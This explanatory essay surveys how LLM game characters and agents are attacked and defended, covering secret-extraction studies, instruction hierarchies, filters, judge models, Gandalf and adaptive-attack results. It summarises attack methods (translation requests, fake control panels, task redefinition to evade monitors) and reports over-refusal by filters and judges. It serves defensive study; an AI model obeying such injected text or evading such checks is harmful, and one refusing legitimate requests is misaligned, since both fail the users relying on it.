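Whether a character was right to believe in a cousin is a matter of opinion. Secrets are easier to study, because a researcher can check whether the hidden information appeared in the output. But even this check can be ambiguous when the secret is part of a story. For example, Shiomi and colleagues tested a nobleman NPC with direct questions, attempts to win his trust, and orders to disregard his instructions, and they judged his replies by hand. They counted three messages as successful: one asked him to trust the player, one dictated a confession for him to repeat, and one told him to pretend he was dreaming.

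In his reply to the dream message, the nobleman mentions rumours about the Shadow Council and how far its influence might reach. An actor playing a man with a guilty secret might say the same, and a player might enjoy the hint. Even if all three leaks are genuine, 3 out of 30 is compatible with a leak rate of about 2 to 27 per cent for this one character. That range assumes the messages are a random sample of what players would try, which they are not.

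Nevan, a study by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, removes the ambiguity by using a random 16-character code as the secret. They took 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface, and fixed the list on 6 October 2026. Each model received a system prompt that contained the code and told it never to reveal it in any form, explicitly including poetry, translation, riddles and games. The attacker, an AI agent directed by a human researcher, could converse with the models over several turns but never saw the code. The test software checked each reply and reported a capture only if the exact code appeared.

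The attacker captured the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82 per cent. Another 17 couldn't reply, for example because they only handled audio, so the rate among the rest was 86 per cent. The remaining 50 never revealed the code. Four more models, released after the researchers had finalised the list, also revealed it.

Most of the successful messages involved no lie about the player's identity or authority. A request to translate the instructions into French worked on 116 models, although the prompt had ruled out translation, and a request to put them into simpler English worked on another 67. Posing as an auditor worked on one model, and building up from small agreements worked on one more. The attacker tried the methods in sequence and set each model aside after the first success against it, so these counts can't be used to rank the methods. The results do show that an ordinary editing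 task can defeat a rule against disclosure. To follow such a rule, a model has to treat translating its instructions as revealing the code, and many models evidently translated the code along with everything else.

The models that revealed the code include several that developers sell or adapt for role-play, such as MythoMax and Euryale, which a small studio might choose for its characters. They also include strong general models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. The 50 that did not reveal it include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Release dates don't fully explain the difference, since GPT-5 kept the code secret while the later GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 revealed it. Towards the end, the researcher directed the agent through roughly 2,700 more conversations, mostly with models that had not yet revealed the code, and obtained it only once more.

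A model that revealed the code once in many attempts counts the same as one that revealed it every time, so 82 per cent is the share of models that revealed it at least once, not the chance that a given message will work. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also point out that a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number than a meaningless code, and that a model that kept the code secret might reveal it under a method they didn't try. The models also had no application state to change. The study is still relevant to games and shops that rely on prompt rules, because an instruction to keep the code secret works in the same way as an instruction to keep the gate shut.

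### Training a model to rank instructions

The strongest objection to this argument is that developers can train a model to give their instructions priority over the user's, and the 50 models that kept the code are evidence for it. This ranking is usually called the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt comes first, followed by the user's messages and then tool results. Some companies add a separate level for application developers.

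Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, define the intended behaviour as a procedure. Start with *B*₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If *Cᵢ* is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, then

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if at least one reply belongs to both sets, and otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction if it can do so while obeying every higher-ranking one, and otherwise ignores it. Suppose the system prompt requires the seal for entry. If the player asks the gatekeeper to speak in rhyme, he can refuse entry in rhyme. If the player orders him to open the gate without the seal, he should ignore the order.

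To teach this, developers need conversations in which instructions conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a simple method in which another language model rewrites half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompt. The model in training earns a reward if it follows the system prompt and still helps with whatever doesn't conflict. Guo and colleagues produced harder conflicts with an attacker model, which proposed a message, tested it against the model in training, and revised it based on the result. A short program scored the replies, and training made the successful kinds of reply more likely. The tasks were simple, such as withholding a PIN or avoiding a certain word, so that failures would mostly come from ranking the instructions wrongly and not from a lack of ability.

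A model could also keep a PIN safe by refusing everything, so the researchers added harmless requests that only looked forbidden to the training and counted refusing them as an error. Without these requests, the model's average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83. A game needs this part of the training as much as the rest, because a gatekeeper who refuses every request is no use to an honest player.

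The training raised the share of replies that respected the higher-ranking instruction from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent across 16 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. The model also improved on kinds of conflict that were absent from its training. Human testers who could revise their attacks succeeded on 11.7 per cent of the tasks they attacked, down from 36.2 per cent. However, an attacker model that the researchers trained against the improved version became more successful as its training went on.

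The training changes how likely each reply is, but it adds no check that the model must pass before producing a forbidden one. Its effect on messages unlike those in training is uncertain. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the resulting boundary brittle because a model can still give the user's request too much weight. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist mainly by recognising familiar attacks, without reliably identifying who is speaking. The improvement that Guo and colleagues found on unfamiliar conflicts suggests that models can learn something more general than a list of known attacks. However, their tests scored replies and not internal representations, so they don't show that the models identify the speaker correctly.

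Better training of this kind would also not stop a player from winning with a false statement of fact, because the hierarchy settles only whose instructions prevail. A player who types that he is holding up the royal seal gives no order that conflicts with the developer's rule, and if the model believes him, it obeys the rule by opening the gate. The winner of Freysa also left the rule in place and misdescribed the tools.

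A developer can add an instruction to trust only the inventory supplied by the program. The player's false statement then conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, and training in the hierarchy should make the model more likely to reject the statement. This helps only with facts that the program has stored. The inventory doesn't record whether the player's apology was sincere or whether the lonely guard has regained hope, so the model has little to judge by except what the player has typed.

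## Can a content filter or a second model catch an exploit?

If the model that runs a game may accept a false claim, the developer can add a separate check on its input and output. The usual choice is a content filter, a classifier that blocks text it classifies as harmful or forbidden. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes filters placed before or after the main model. They label each input or output safe or unsafe, and the program replaces unsafe output with a standard refusal. Developers like filters because they can add one without changing the main model.

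### What filters learn to recognise

*GLiGuard* (2026) presents a filter that performs four classifications. It labels the user's prompt safe or unsafe before the model replies, then labels the reply the same way. It checks whether the reply is a refusal, and counts refusals as safe. It assigns harmful text to one or more of 14 kinds of harm. It also checks the prompt for known jailbreak strategies and labels it unsafe if it finds any.

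The filter's developers list the kinds of harm beforehand. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the list for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which includes violent crime, sexual content, hate, self-harm, defamation and breaches of privacy. Nothing on the list resembles a false statement about an inventory. It also includes property crime, so such a filter might flag a player for picking a merchant's pocket, an ordinary move in a fantasy game.

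Other filters look only for prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested several and found that most are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks, so they learn what attacks usually look like.

A content filter that reads only the conversation can miss a false claim about the state of a game. For example, a merchant in a game may offer to pay for the return of a lost chest. One player finds the chest and types "I give you the chest", while another types the same words without having looked for it. The sentence contains nothing harmful and gives the model no instruction, and only the stored inventory shows which player is lying. *ProGuard* (2025) defines a guard model as one that judges the user's query, and optionally the reply, against a fixed list of categories, so it doesn't receive the inventory. If the main model accepts both claims and gives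 the same reply, the filter receives identical text in both cases and, however it is trained, can only block both players or neither.

Some newer filters, such as the one proposed in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), accept categories that the developer writes. A studio could add a category for handing over objects that the player doesn't own, but the filter would need the inventory to apply it. A language model that uses the inventory to decide whether the player's claim is true is a judge model, discussed below.

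Filters are useful when the harm lies in the text itself. A classifier can recognise sexual passages, such as the explicit replies in RyzaChat, without knowing anything about the player's inventory. An injection detector can also stop state exploits that look like attacks. A detector trained on similar messages might well have flagged the winning message in Freysa, which imitated an administrator's terminal. But a detector would have had no reason to flag what the player wrote in *Where Winds Meet*, which echoed a character's last words. Attackers who adapt to a detector can also disguise messages that it would otherwise catch, as the next section describes.

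Detectors also flag harmless prompts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defences came to rely on a phrase's position in the input, particular trigger words and the topic, and so refused harmless requests. Researchers often measure this with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a filter called Granite wrongly flagged 1.77 per cent of prompts with one such word and 10.62 per cent of those with three. WildGuard's rate rose from 0.88 to 2.65 per cent, while two other filters flagged none. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), NotInject's creators warn that it may underestimate false alarms on realistic prompts. Game dialogue is likely to be difficult for these detectors, because a player in a spy story may legitimately tell a soldier to ignore his orders and reveal the secret password.

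When most users are honest, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can block more honest messages than attacks. If one message in a thousand is an attack and the detector wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the rest, it blocks about twenty honest messages for every attack it could catch.

### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon, the early text adventure mentioned above, had trouble even with content that filters are meant to catch. In early 2021, players were using it to produce stories about the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude, the game's developer, wrote in AI Dungeon's later apology, *OpenAI and Filters*, that it noticed these stories and raised the matter with OpenAI, then its only supplier of models. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), a new monitoring system revealed the problem and OpenAI asked Latitude to act at once. Latitude had to either use OpenAI's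 filter, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence, or quickly build its own, and it chose to build its own.

The filter appeared in April 2021 and flagged innocent sentences. TechSpot reported that it censored a player who turned on an "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player describes a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged just after a swear word. The filter also stopped the same player, in the role of a mother, from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of passages that the filter should have caught but didn't.

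Latitude penalized players based on these verdicts, which made the errors much more harmful. The software banned players automatically, sometimes wrongly, and staff read private stories that it had flagged. Some of the banned players had not written the offending text. Latitude had trained its model on data that contained such material, and the model sometimes produced it unprompted. The game's Google Play rating fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business.

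In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading players' stories. It also stopped blocking players whose input triggered OpenAI's filter, and instead sent those requests to its own models, which Techdirt notes were slower. Latitude later changed its main supplier and began restricting the model instead of the player. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the game now generates several replies to each input, so that if the filter rejects one, the player can get another. Players face no penalty when the model reaches a limit, and Latitude doesn't moderate private single-player stories. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* adds that a player who thinks the filter has made a mistake can press a button and continue.

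These changes limited the harm from the filter's mistakes, so the filter did not have to be perfect. This was possible because a private story affects few people besides its author. A shop could not offer a similar button to a customer it had refused a refund.

### A judge that can see the state

Unlike a content filter, a judge model can check a player's action against the stored facts, because its input can include them. In *CriticaLLM*, the automated game master introduced in the first section, the judge receives the player's text, a description of the room, what the character can see and the current state of the game. It answers a series of questions about the action before ruling on it. If a player tries to open a chest two squares away, the judge has the information needed to rule that the chest is out of reach.

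Berlaimont and colleagues tested whether players could talk the judge out of a correct refusal. They tried 11 kinds of persuasion: begging, humour, flattery, urgency, claims of authority, calling the action normal, calling it trivial, inventing a background to justify it, lying about the rules or the state, rewording the action, and inserting a field that imitated the judge's own output. They wrote 10 prompts for each kind and ran each prompt 20 times because the replies vary randomly. This gave 2,200 rulings for each of the four models tested as judge: Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, Mistral Small and GPT-4o-mini.

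The judge refused most of the time, but how often depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, allowed the forbidden action much more often than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which was the most resistant of the four models. All four date from before 2025. A current model might do better, though Chen and colleagues found no steady improvement from one release to the next in their tests of rule judges.

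Berlaimont and colleagues gave the whole system to nine experienced role-players, who filled in a questionnaire. Asked whether the checks were easy to bypass, three answered "yes", three "rather yes", two "rather no" and one "no". With only nine players, the true share who find bypassing easy could be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent, assuming they were a random sample. Their answers are still hard to reconcile with a judge that usually refuses.

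Part of the explanation may be that the test and the questionnaire measured different things. The test used fixed prompts, and running one 20 times shows only how consistent the judge is with that wording. A refused player can read the judge's reason and write a new prompt that answers it. Players may also remember one success and forget several failures. The questionnaire didn't define a bypass, so some players may have counted actions that the judge accepted too readily, even when they weren't trying to cheat. For a game that keeps consequential state, the players' experience is probably the better guide, since real users will also rephrase.

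Giving a model the facts is evidently not enough to make it rule correctly. In the *Call of Cthulhu* experiment by Chen and colleagues, every model received the true situation and an instruction to rule strictly by it. The models still waived 3.63 per cent of required dice rolls when the player described his action plainly, and 17.05 per cent when he added a plausible but irrelevant reason, although the facts were the same. Neither of the two models tested that reason at length before answering was more reliable than average. A judge model reads the state and the player's argument in one input, so the argument can affect how it applies the state.

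A judge placed in front of the game master also covers only part of the path to the stored state. In *CriticaLLM*, it checks what the player types. It runs too early to catch the error if the game master misunderstands a valid action and describes a result that the rules don't allow.

### The cost of a strict judge

All nine players had at least one action rejected as incoherent, although most of them were playing fairly. Six said the rejections were "rather" legitimate, none said they were fully legitimate, and the other three leaned towards saying they were not. Six thought the checks helped their immersion and three did not.

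Two of the rejections that Berlaimont and colleagues describe did not involve cheating. The judge rejected a player's attempt to shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical beings. It also rejected a female character's attempt to leave the group and explore, on the grounds that a girl should not explore the dungeon alone, but accepted the same action from a male character. In both cases the model applied an assumption from outside the game. The assumption about girls is a prejudice, and the one about ghosts, though reasonable, may be wrong in this particular dungeon.

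Such errors are likely when a developer asks a judge whether an action is coherent, because the judge can then draw on everything it has learned about the world. Chen and colleagues asked only whether the action needed a dice roll, and their models called for an unnecessary one in just 0.08 per cent of routine cases. Even with this narrower question, Claude models refused to rule on 43 samples, mostly ones in which the player used the Medicine skill, perhaps because treating a fictional wound resembled a request for medical advice.

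Strictness may also make a game duller. Six of the nine players felt their choices had little or no effect on the story, and five felt the game tended not to understand their intentions. Berlaimont and colleagues attribute this partly to the short memory they gave the game master, and partly to a conflict between keeping the plot coherent and letting players change it. A judge that rejects whatever doesn't fit the plot will reject some of the inventions that people play these games for.

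### Scoring attackers and honest users separately

A developer choosing between a lenient and a strict check needs to measure both kinds of error. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this. They treat attackers and honest users as separate groups, both of which use the application in sessions of one or more messages. An attacker can use each reply to improve his next message, so his attack has to be measured over the whole session.

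For a defence *D*, the score is

*V*(*D*) = (1 − *λ*) *Q*(*D*) + *λ* *R*(*D*).

*Q* stands for security, which Pfister and colleagues measure by the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers' sessions in which no attack succeeds. *R* stands for usefulness, measured by the session completion rate, the share of honest sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer chooses the weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, according to how much honest users matter compared with attackers. A defence that blocks every message gets *Q* = 1 and *R* = 0, while having no defence gives *R* = 1 and usually a low *Q*.

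In an invented example, a content filter for a game with a gatekeeper stops 30 per cent of attackers and leaves 97 per cent of honest sessions undisturbed. A judge model stops 80 per cent of attackers but leaves only 85 per cent of honest sessions undisturbed. Each defence's score is a weighted average of its two rates, where *λ* is the weight on honest sessions. With equal weights (*λ* = 0.5), the filter scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.635 and the judge 0.825. If the developer cares mainly about honest players and sets *λ* = 0.9, the filter scores 0.903 and the judge 0.845. The scores are equal when *λ* is about 0.81. A developer might reasonably choose a higher value for a solo adventure and a lower one for a shop that pays refunds.

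*Q* and *R* are shares within their own groups, so the score doesn't depend on how many attackers there are. A developer who expects one attacker per thousand players has to adjust *λ* to account for that. The score also counts every successful attack as equally bad, as Pfister and colleagues acknowledge, even though one success in Freysa emptied the pool and one in *Where Winds Meet* gained a point of Musicality.

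Long sessions worsen *R*. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 2 per cent of honest messages. If the errors are independent, a player who sends 20 honest messages gets through without an interruption with probability 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. About a third of honest sessions of that length would therefore be interrupted.

The attack data came from Gandalf, a public game in which players try to extract a password from a language model. For five weeks in October and November 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran a version that randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Players proved that an attack had worked by entering the password, so nobody had to judge whether a message was malicious.

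To represent honest users, the study used 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 borderline ones written for the test, which are legitimate but contain something suspicious. One borderline prompt asks how passkeys differ from passwords, and another asks for a story in which a guard won't let a party of adventurers into a tavern. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini as a general chatbot.

| Defence | Attackers' sessions that failed | Ordinary prompts wrongly blocked | Borderline prompts wrongly blocked |
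|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction to keep the password secret | 38% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Short instruction and a search for forbidden words | 66% | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| Short instruction and a second model as checker | 56% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Long, detailed instruction | 88% | 0.1% | 11.9% |
| Long instruction, word search and checker together | 100% | 2.2% | 32.2% |

The combined defence blocks about one ordinary prompt in fifty but nearly one borderline prompt in three, so its usefulness depends on which kind an application's users tend to write. Players in a game about guards and secrets would probably write many borderline messages. Developers should therefore measure how often the defence wrongly rejects their own players' messages, as Pfister and colleagues recommend.

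The rows aren't a fair ranking of the techniques. Pfister and colleagues put more work into the long instruction than into the checker, and they warn against general conclusions about which type is better. Players also had to beat the short instruction before they faced the next three defences, and had to beat all three before they faced the combination. With GPT-4, the combined defence stopped 78 per cent of attackers' sessions. The long instruction also made GPT-4's typical reply to an ordinary prompt about 15 per cent shorter, a drawback that the blocking figures don't measure.

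The second model did worse than Pfister and colleagues expected, especially with GPT-3.5, where only 15 per cent of attackers' sessions failed. It received the password, the player's message and the reply, and had to decide whether the reply revealed the password, so it had the relevant fact, as a judge in a game would. Pfister and colleagues suggest that it failed because the same model wrote and checked the replies and was open to the same attacks in both roles. It was also better at recognising tricks that resembled the examples in its instructions than new ones. The manager in Anthropic's shop, which accepted the forged board minutes, also ran on the same model as the shopkeeper.

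The main result is that combining different defences helps, but blocking a message whenever any one of them flags it is not always the best rule. Pfister and colleagues took the last message from each session, set aside those that the short instruction already stopped, and ran the rest against the word search, the checker and the long instruction. Only 14.5 per cent of the attacks triggered all three, so the defences were catching different attacks. Blocking a message when any defence flagged it stopped 87 per cent of the attacks but let only 62 per cent of the borderline prompts through. Blocking only when all three flagged it stopped 15 per cent of the attacks and let 99 per cent of those prompts through. With *λ* = 0.5, the first rule scores 0.75 and the second 0.57, while an intermediate rule scores highest, at 0.79.

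Narrowing the application's task also helped. With GPT-4o-mini, players solved an average of 1.50 levels against the general chatbot, 1.12 against one that was supposed to talk only about wizards, and 1.01 against one that only summarised text. A game character limited to one subject may be somewhat easier to protect than an open-ended assistant, although players can talk to it about fewer things.

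The last of their measures ends a session after a fixed number of flagged messages. Some attackers had won with a message that none of the defences caught, but many of them had triggered a flag earlier. With the combined defence and a limit of three flags, 75 per cent of these attacks would have failed. Honest players would seldom reach the limit if wrongful flags are rare. In the example of 20 messages with a 2 per cent error rate, fewer than 1 per cent of them would.

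All of this evidence concerns a password, and every attempt to extract it is an attack. But in a game about persuasion, honest players are also supposed to try to change the gatekeeper's mind. If the judge flags every argument it finds unconvincing, a limit of three flags will eject people who are just bad at the game. The flags also have to carry over from one conversation to the next. Otherwise, players who can restart freely, as they can in *Where Winds Meet*, can clear their flags by doing so.

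## How well do these defences hold when the attacker adapts?

Researchers often test a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks and counting how many succeed. This makes tests easy to run and compare, but the listed attacks worked against earlier models, and developers have often trained newer models and filters on similar text. A low count may therefore show only that the defence recognises old attacks, not that it would stop a player who writes a different message after the first one fails.

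An adaptive attack is designed or revised to beat a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes most such attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes some messages, scores each by how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising, and revises them for the next round. For example, if a player tells the gatekeeper that the captain sent him and the gatekeeper asks to see the captain's letter, the attempt has failed, but the player now knows to mention a letter in the next one.

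### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, ran this loop against 12 published defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

Eight of the twelve defences were tested on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent reads messages and calendars and acts through tools. The attacker plants text in something the agent will read, and succeeds if the agent makes a particular tool call, such as sending an email to a stranger. The other four defences were tested against requests for harmful information or attempts to divert the model to a different task.

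The researchers attacked in four ways. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which token changes would make the desired output more likely, so they need a copy of the model. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 of these sessions per case and adjusted the attacking model to favour whatever had scored well. The search attack keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model rewrite a sample of them. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10, which lets the search build on attempts that have not yet succeeded. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which people wrote attacks by hand and could watch the agent's tool calls.

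Three of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still acts on it. Against these two defences, fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1 per cent of cases, but the search succeeded in more than 95 per cent against each. The 1 per cent figure overstates how well spotlighting works, because it comes from a model that its developers had trained to resist injection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed attacks succeeded in 28 per cent of cases. The third defence, RPO, automatically optimises a safety prompt against known jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it in 98 per cent of cases.

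Defences that train the model on known attacks did no better. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, but the search raised this to 96 per cent. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against the other two trained defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search got past three of the four filters in at least 90 per cent of cases, and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71 per cent. Many of the successful texts resembled routine office messages, such as a note that a new policy required an extra step. A filter strict enough to block them would also block legitimate messages. PIGuard already had this problem, since the agent completed 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with the filter and 74 per cent without it.

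The last two defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attack got past it by redefining the task instead of ordering the model to abandon it, much as the winner of Freysa redefined the tools. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text. An attacker who knew this design wrote instructions that applied only when the task wasn't a summary, and succeeded in 95 per cent of cases.

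In the table, adaptive success is the share of 80 office scenarios in which the search found at least one working text within 800 tries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attacks | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
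| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Anyone who had used them to test a defence on that model would have reported perfect protection, even if the defence had no effect.

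GPT-5 Mini also resisted the search better. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-level defences add no robustness, but spotlighting cut the search's success rate against this model from 75 to 47 per cent. They expect a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Human attackers did even better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the contest covered, the participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69 per cent. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75 per cent. Yet most submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent succeeded, depending on how long the model reasoned. This rate alone would mislead a developer into thinking the system was nearly safe.

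### Which limits matter for players

The office tests assume an honest user and a third party who plants text. In a game, the user is the attacker, so some of these defences would need redesigning. Prompt sandwiching, for example, would repeat the player's message, so a developer would have to repeat the rule about the seal instead. The experiments don't test that version.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. Few players could afford to train an attacking model. But the search was allowed 800 tries, and where it succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. A determined player can send that many messages in an evening. The player's main disadvantage is that he sees only the character's reply, while the search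 saw the filters' confidence scores.

The researchers chose an attack for each defence in isolation, but they also ran the search against MetaSecAlign with each of the other office defences added. The search still succeeded in 64 to 99 per cent of scenarios, and PIGuard made the largest difference. These results are weaker evidence about a system that combines several filters with a strong current model.

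The office tests probably make these defences look stronger than they would be in a game. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and an email to a stranger looks at least slightly suspicious, but opening a gate in a story seems neither harmful nor suspicious. The office tests also place the attack in a single text, whereas a player can build up to a request over a conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the network company Cisco, found that testing models over several turns changed their safety ranking.

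### Defences published since

Other work supports the main finding but differs on the size of the effect. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. This gap is much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found. Even so, some defences that did best against the fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

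Newer defence papers vary in how carefully they test adaptive attacks. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from a document, and tests it against an attack designed with full knowledge of how it works. The attack succeeded in 4.76 per cent of cases on one set of documents and 23.20 per cent on a set of longer ones. These rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the attack uses only one way around the filter, planting two passages instead of one. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only against fixed attacks. It also reports an automated adaptive attack, but in most cases the attack never scored above zero, so it had nothing to improve on. The paper does not count this as a success for the defence, because a failed search doesn't show that no attack exists.

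*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a longer test, in which an attacking model revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine differently protected systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all the secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed them, but took longer. The only defence with no leaks, in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it.

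### What current models achieve

Most published figures on newer models concern indirect injection. They come from system cards, in which developers report their tests of a model, and from Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks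 that worked when the contest ended.

One attack template from the contest told the agent that it was inside a simulation and supplied a fake control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This template is especially relevant to games, where every conversation is already part of a fiction.

Later models resist prompt injection better than older ones. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison of several models on a Gray Swan test, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from Gray Swan's newer public tracker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report that attacks on older models succeeded more often with repeated attempts.

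| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
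| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 20.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | – | 2.3% in 15 | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | – | 94.3% in 15 | iAfrica |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. Within a test, an attacker with 15 attempts at Claude Opus 5 is ten times as likely to succeed as an attacker with one. The kind of task matters as much as the number of attempts. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in most cases by the 200th attempt when it operated a screen, but never in 200 attempts when it wrote code in a restricted setting.

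Some of the best results also depend on protection outside the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, but the model was running in Anthropic's own software. A studio that connects the same model to a game can't assume it will get the same protection.

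Direct injection is the case closest to a player's attack. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI measured GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection. However, the direct test concerns conflicts between instructions, so it doesn't cover false statements of fact, such as a player's claim to hold the royal seal.

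### Attackers that use the same models

In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave current models a harder test. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated jobs, such as booking tutors and recording health data. The user asks for something that needs only the first set of tools. The attacker plants text in a tool's result and succeeds if the agent calls a particular tool from the second set with the right values.

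Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless target calls so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger. A call that adds a sword to an inventory doesn't look dangerous either, so the study is a better guide to games than most, even though the injection is indirect.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 texts, for a total of 320, and the agents shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. With Gemini 4 Argon running the attack, they got these results:

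| Defending model | Scenarios broken within 150 tries | Scenarios broken within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

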